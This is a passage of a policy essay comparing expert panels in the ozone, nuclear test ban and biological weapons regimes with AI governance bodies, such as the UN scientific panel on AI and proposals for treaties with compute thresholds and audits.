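In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve their production and use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, by 1999. Earlier research had helped persuade them, but they signed before scientists had settled what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. Scientists blamed CFCs in a major review the following March. Agreement was also easier because the United States had already banned most CFC aerosols and DuPont, the largest American CFC producer, expected to sell substitutes.

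The experts mattered more after 1987, because the protocol included a way to tighten its limits:

1. At least every four years, panels of experts assess the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its costs.
2. Any member government can propose an adjustment to the limits on a chemical the protocol already covers. Other members receive the proposal at least six months before they meet.
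3. Members look for consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting.
4. The adjustment binds every member six months after formal notice, including those that opposed it, and nobody has to ratify it.

Governments used this procedure in 1990 to set a 2000 deadline for ending the use of these CFCs, and in 1992 to move the deadline for industrial countries up to 1996. Adding a new chemical is harder because it requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In 2016, members agreed on an amendment to cut hydrofluorocarbons, a group of substitutes that warm the climate, and the US Senate took almost six years to approve it.

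The panels advise governments, which make every adjustment. The technology panel still had considerable influence because its members included engineers from companies that used the chemicals. Officials could ask how quickly a factory could stop cleaning circuit boards with CFCs and get an answer from someone who had tried it. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson gives this kind of technical assessment much of the credit for the rapid cuts.

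Governments also changed what each country stood to gain. In 1990 they set up the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries pay the extra cost of compliance in developing ones. For example, if a refrigerator factory's equipment would cost $3 million with CFCs and $5 million without them, the fund could cover the $2 million difference. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined the protocol, as both soon did. Seven developing and seven industrial countries run the fund. Developing countries also had ten extra years to meet the limits, while countries that stayed outside the protocol faced trade restrictions.

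The ozone panels therefore worked on a problem that governments had already decided to address, and governments that might otherwise have refused to take part were offered money. The panels are the best evidence that experts can strengthen an existing agreement. AI lacks one of the conditions that helped, because companies could profit from replacing CFCs, but frontier developers have no obvious substitute to sell if they are barred from training a model.

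### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but includes no inspections. In 1991 its members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine the scientific and technical side of verifying compliance. The group studied 21 measures in 1992 and 1993, including declarations, satellite images and visits to laboratories. It concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations could strengthen the convention.

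Governments began negotiating a protocol in January 1995. By spring 2001 the chair had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. In July the United States rejected the text, arguing that it wouldn't detect cheating and would put defence secrets and confidential business information at risk. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the members suspended their conference in disarray.

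The American objection was partly technical. A small plant can make vaccines one month and weapons the next, so inspectors who find nothing haven't proved much. Supporters of the protocol mostly accepted this, but they wanted to make cheating riskier and more expensive, even if inspectors couldn't catch every cheat. The two sides could agree on what inspections might find and still disagree about whether weak inspections were better than none. There were also political disputes. Some developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen export controls on biological equipment, but Western governments refused. The American rejection also meant that other reluctant states didn't have to reject the text themselves.

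The VEREX experts had also agreed on much less than the seismologists. Their "could strengthen" finding was modest, and they reached it mostly by evaluating measures on paper. The seismologists tested a whole system around the world and could estimate how small an explosion it would detect. When experts are said to agree, it is useful to know whether they agree that a method might help or that it catches a known share of violations.

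| | Nuclear test ban | Ozone | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What experts agreed on | A monitoring system, tried worldwide | Causes and substitutes, with regular updates | That some measures together could help |
| What governments agreed on | A treaty in 1996, still not in force | A treaty in 1987, tightened several times | No protocol |
| Did expert work make a deal possible? | Yes, it seems | Mostly the later cuts | Not enough to win over the United States |
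| Did expert work bring a deal about? | No | Not alone | No |

A large AI training run, like a nuclear explosion, gives monitors something to look for. A finished model is more like a biological sample, because people can use it for harmless or harmful work. Three cases can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that experts are more likely to build a convincing system for monitoring training than for monitoring use.

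### Four mandates for experts

Governments can ask experts to describe a problem, recommend what to do about it, adjust rules within political limits, or verify that states obey those rules.

| Mandate | What the experts do | Older example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe | Report what researchers know and where they disagree | The UN's climate panel | The UN scientific panel; the International AI Safety Report |
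| Recommend | Say which option they favour | The ozone treaty's technology panel | The UN's former advisory body on AI; the network of AI institutes, on test methods |
| Adjust | Change a number or list within agreed limits | None of the three treaties; in the ozone treaty, governments adjust on experts' advice | None between states |
| Verify | Collect evidence of whether states comply | The test ban's monitoring system | None between states |

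These categories overlap a little. VEREX, for example, evaluated options without quite recommending a treaty. Governments keep some control even over experts who verify compliance. The test-ban commission's analysts locate suspicious events and send the data to member governments, which decide whether an event was a nuclear test.

AI bodies mostly have the two weaker mandates. The institutes' joint tests have improved methods for measuring models, but no state has to accept their results. METR can check some of Anthropic's claims at the company's invitation, not under an agreement between two governments. The closest example of an adjusting mandate is the European Commission's power to update the computing threshold in the AI Act, but the Commission is a political body that takes expert advice.

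### A panel that describes but doesn't recommend

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits the UN panel to "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" reports on non-military AI. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said they were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, the Inquirer reported. The American delegate objected that the selection wasn't transparent.

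The panel released its first report on 1 July 2026. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, did not recommend policies because they feared that doing so would politicise the evidence (Tanner and colleagues; Mila, the institute Bengio founded). Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said the report gives decision makers a shared scientific language (UN News, 2026).

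The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments can either make major decisions with too little evidence or wait for better evidence and perhaps act too late. The report also comes close to giving advice when it calls platforms for dialogue between governments, developers and scientists "critical" and a UN-based platform "one promising option". The suggestion is mild and may be sensible, but it comes from a UN panel and would give the UN a larger role.

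*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) examines how the panel protects itself from governments and companies. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much they gave or on what conditions. Its report warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own models, yet uses evidence from developers and groups close to them. It also claims "broad consensus" without showing how members handled their disagreements. Tucker and colleagues stress that they have no evidence of improper influence. Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism does not come from opponents of the idea.

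Most of these complaints are fair and would be easy to address. The General Assembly already requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, and the panel could publish those disclosures. It could also say how confident members are in each finding and set out the main dissenting views. Tucker and colleagues suggest pooling donations so that no government pays for a particular report, but that would need help from the donors.

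Independence from governments is harder to judge, because governments are the panel's intended readers. When states negotiated the panel's terms, developing countries wanted governments to have some administrative role and more say in nominations. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change lets governments approve its summaries line by line. This can weaken the wording, but a government will find it harder to dismiss a summary it has approved. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a middle option, an advisory council that could review the AI panel's report and add notes to it.

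The other main scientific assessment is the International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned after the Bletchley summit. Bengio chairs it, and 33 countries contributed to the first full edition in January 2025. It concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI, whereas the UN panel also covers benefits and development. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in their discussion saw growing agreement about risks, partly because of these two reports. But agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be, because Bengio also co-leads the UN panel, and the panel cites the Safety Report when it describes the evidence dilemma.

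The co-chairs' caution is understandable, because the United States voted against the panel and a list of recommended policies would give it another reason to reject the findings. But the ozone treaty's technology panel became useful by answering practical questions that governments asked. The UN panel could do the same without choosing a policy, for example by explaining which monitoring methods would work if governments wanted to limit large training runs. The panel says it is ready to accept new tasks from member states, so governments could ask it that question.

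### A treaty that experts would update

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would give experts much stronger powers. AI safety institutes would set a computing threshold and revise it as technology changes. They would conduct mandatory audits of developers training models above the threshold, partly with access to the models' inner workings. If they found an unacceptable risk, states would have to make sure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it would need both the United States and China.

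Better algorithms are a good technical reason to let the threshold change. If they halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to 1.25 × 10²⁴ after three years to catch equally able models. If every change needed ratification, the number would soon be out of date. Some researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues want a review every couple of months.

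Choosing the threshold at which regulation begins is much less technical. The proposals reviewed in the paper set it between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold range. The spread partly reflects differences in how much risk each proposal would allow and how many developers it would regulate. Lowering the threshold can also extend the treaty to companies whose country agreed to it on the understanding that they would be exempt.

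The proposed treaty therefore goes further than the ozone treaty. The ozone panels can tell governments that a faster cut is feasible, but only governments can order it. Scholefield and colleagues would let institutes change the threshold and decide that a risk is unacceptable, which is a judgement about values as well as evidence. The institutes also belong to governments, so an American company could face a pause partly because of a finding by a Chinese state body, or vice versa. Either government seems very unlikely to agree to that in 2026.

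The tests may not be ready for this role either. The paper quotes the UK's institute as saying its evaluations can't certify that a system is safe. Scholefield and colleagues recognise the problem and call for more research. They also call for measures that governments could adopt sooner, such as security audits of developers and rules requiring cloud companies to know who rents their computers.

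A treaty closer to the ozone model would be easier to accept. Governments could write the acceptable level of risk into the text and let institutes recommend a threshold between, say, 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations. Each change would take effect after six months unless a large majority of members rejected it. Governments would need a new agreement to move outside that range or to replace computing power with another measure. This would be slower than letting the institutes decide, but governments would know in advance how much authority they were giving up.

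### Building the tools first

The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" asks for the tools needed to slow AI development before anyone decides whether to slow it. This is the weak form of the claim that technical agreement leads to political agreement. A government can support research on monitoring computing power without agreeing that a slowdown is a good idea. Seismologists did something similar from 1976, when the United States and the Soviet Union worked on seismic stations while both were still testing nuclear bombs.

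AI probably leaves less time for this technical work. The seismologists' group took about 20 months to deliver its first full report and eight years to run its first global trial. The UN panel cites a study that found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months. At that pace, the tasks would become 7 to 32 times as long in 20 months. A tool designed for today's training methods could be out of date before states finish testing it.

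A more political objection is that technical work lets governments put off hard choices. A government that opposes a limit can say that verification isn't good enough, pay for more research and appear cooperative. The test ban supports this objection, because testing continued for decades after monitoring had reached the level governments once said they needed. Experts can also add to the delay without meaning to, since they can nearly always find something to improve.

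Governments that didn't want a nuclear test ban would have refused one even without the seismologists. The seismologists' work didn't cause the underground tests, and it made verification a less convincing excuse for refusing a ban. When politics changed in the early 1990s, diplomats already had a tested design for a monitoring system, and they finished the treaty text in under three years. Without that design, they might have spent those years arguing about instruments and missed the chance to agree on a treaty.

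This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the tools have to come first. In the ozone treaty, governments began with a moderate cut that didn't depend on what the panels later found, then used the panels to decide how much faster to go. For AI, they could start with a duty to report very large training runs and strengthen it as monitoring improves. Starting with a commitment is better when governments already want some agreement, because the first step doesn't have to wait for the research. When they don't want one, as the American government didn't want a test ban for most of the 1980s, building the tools may be the most that experts can do.
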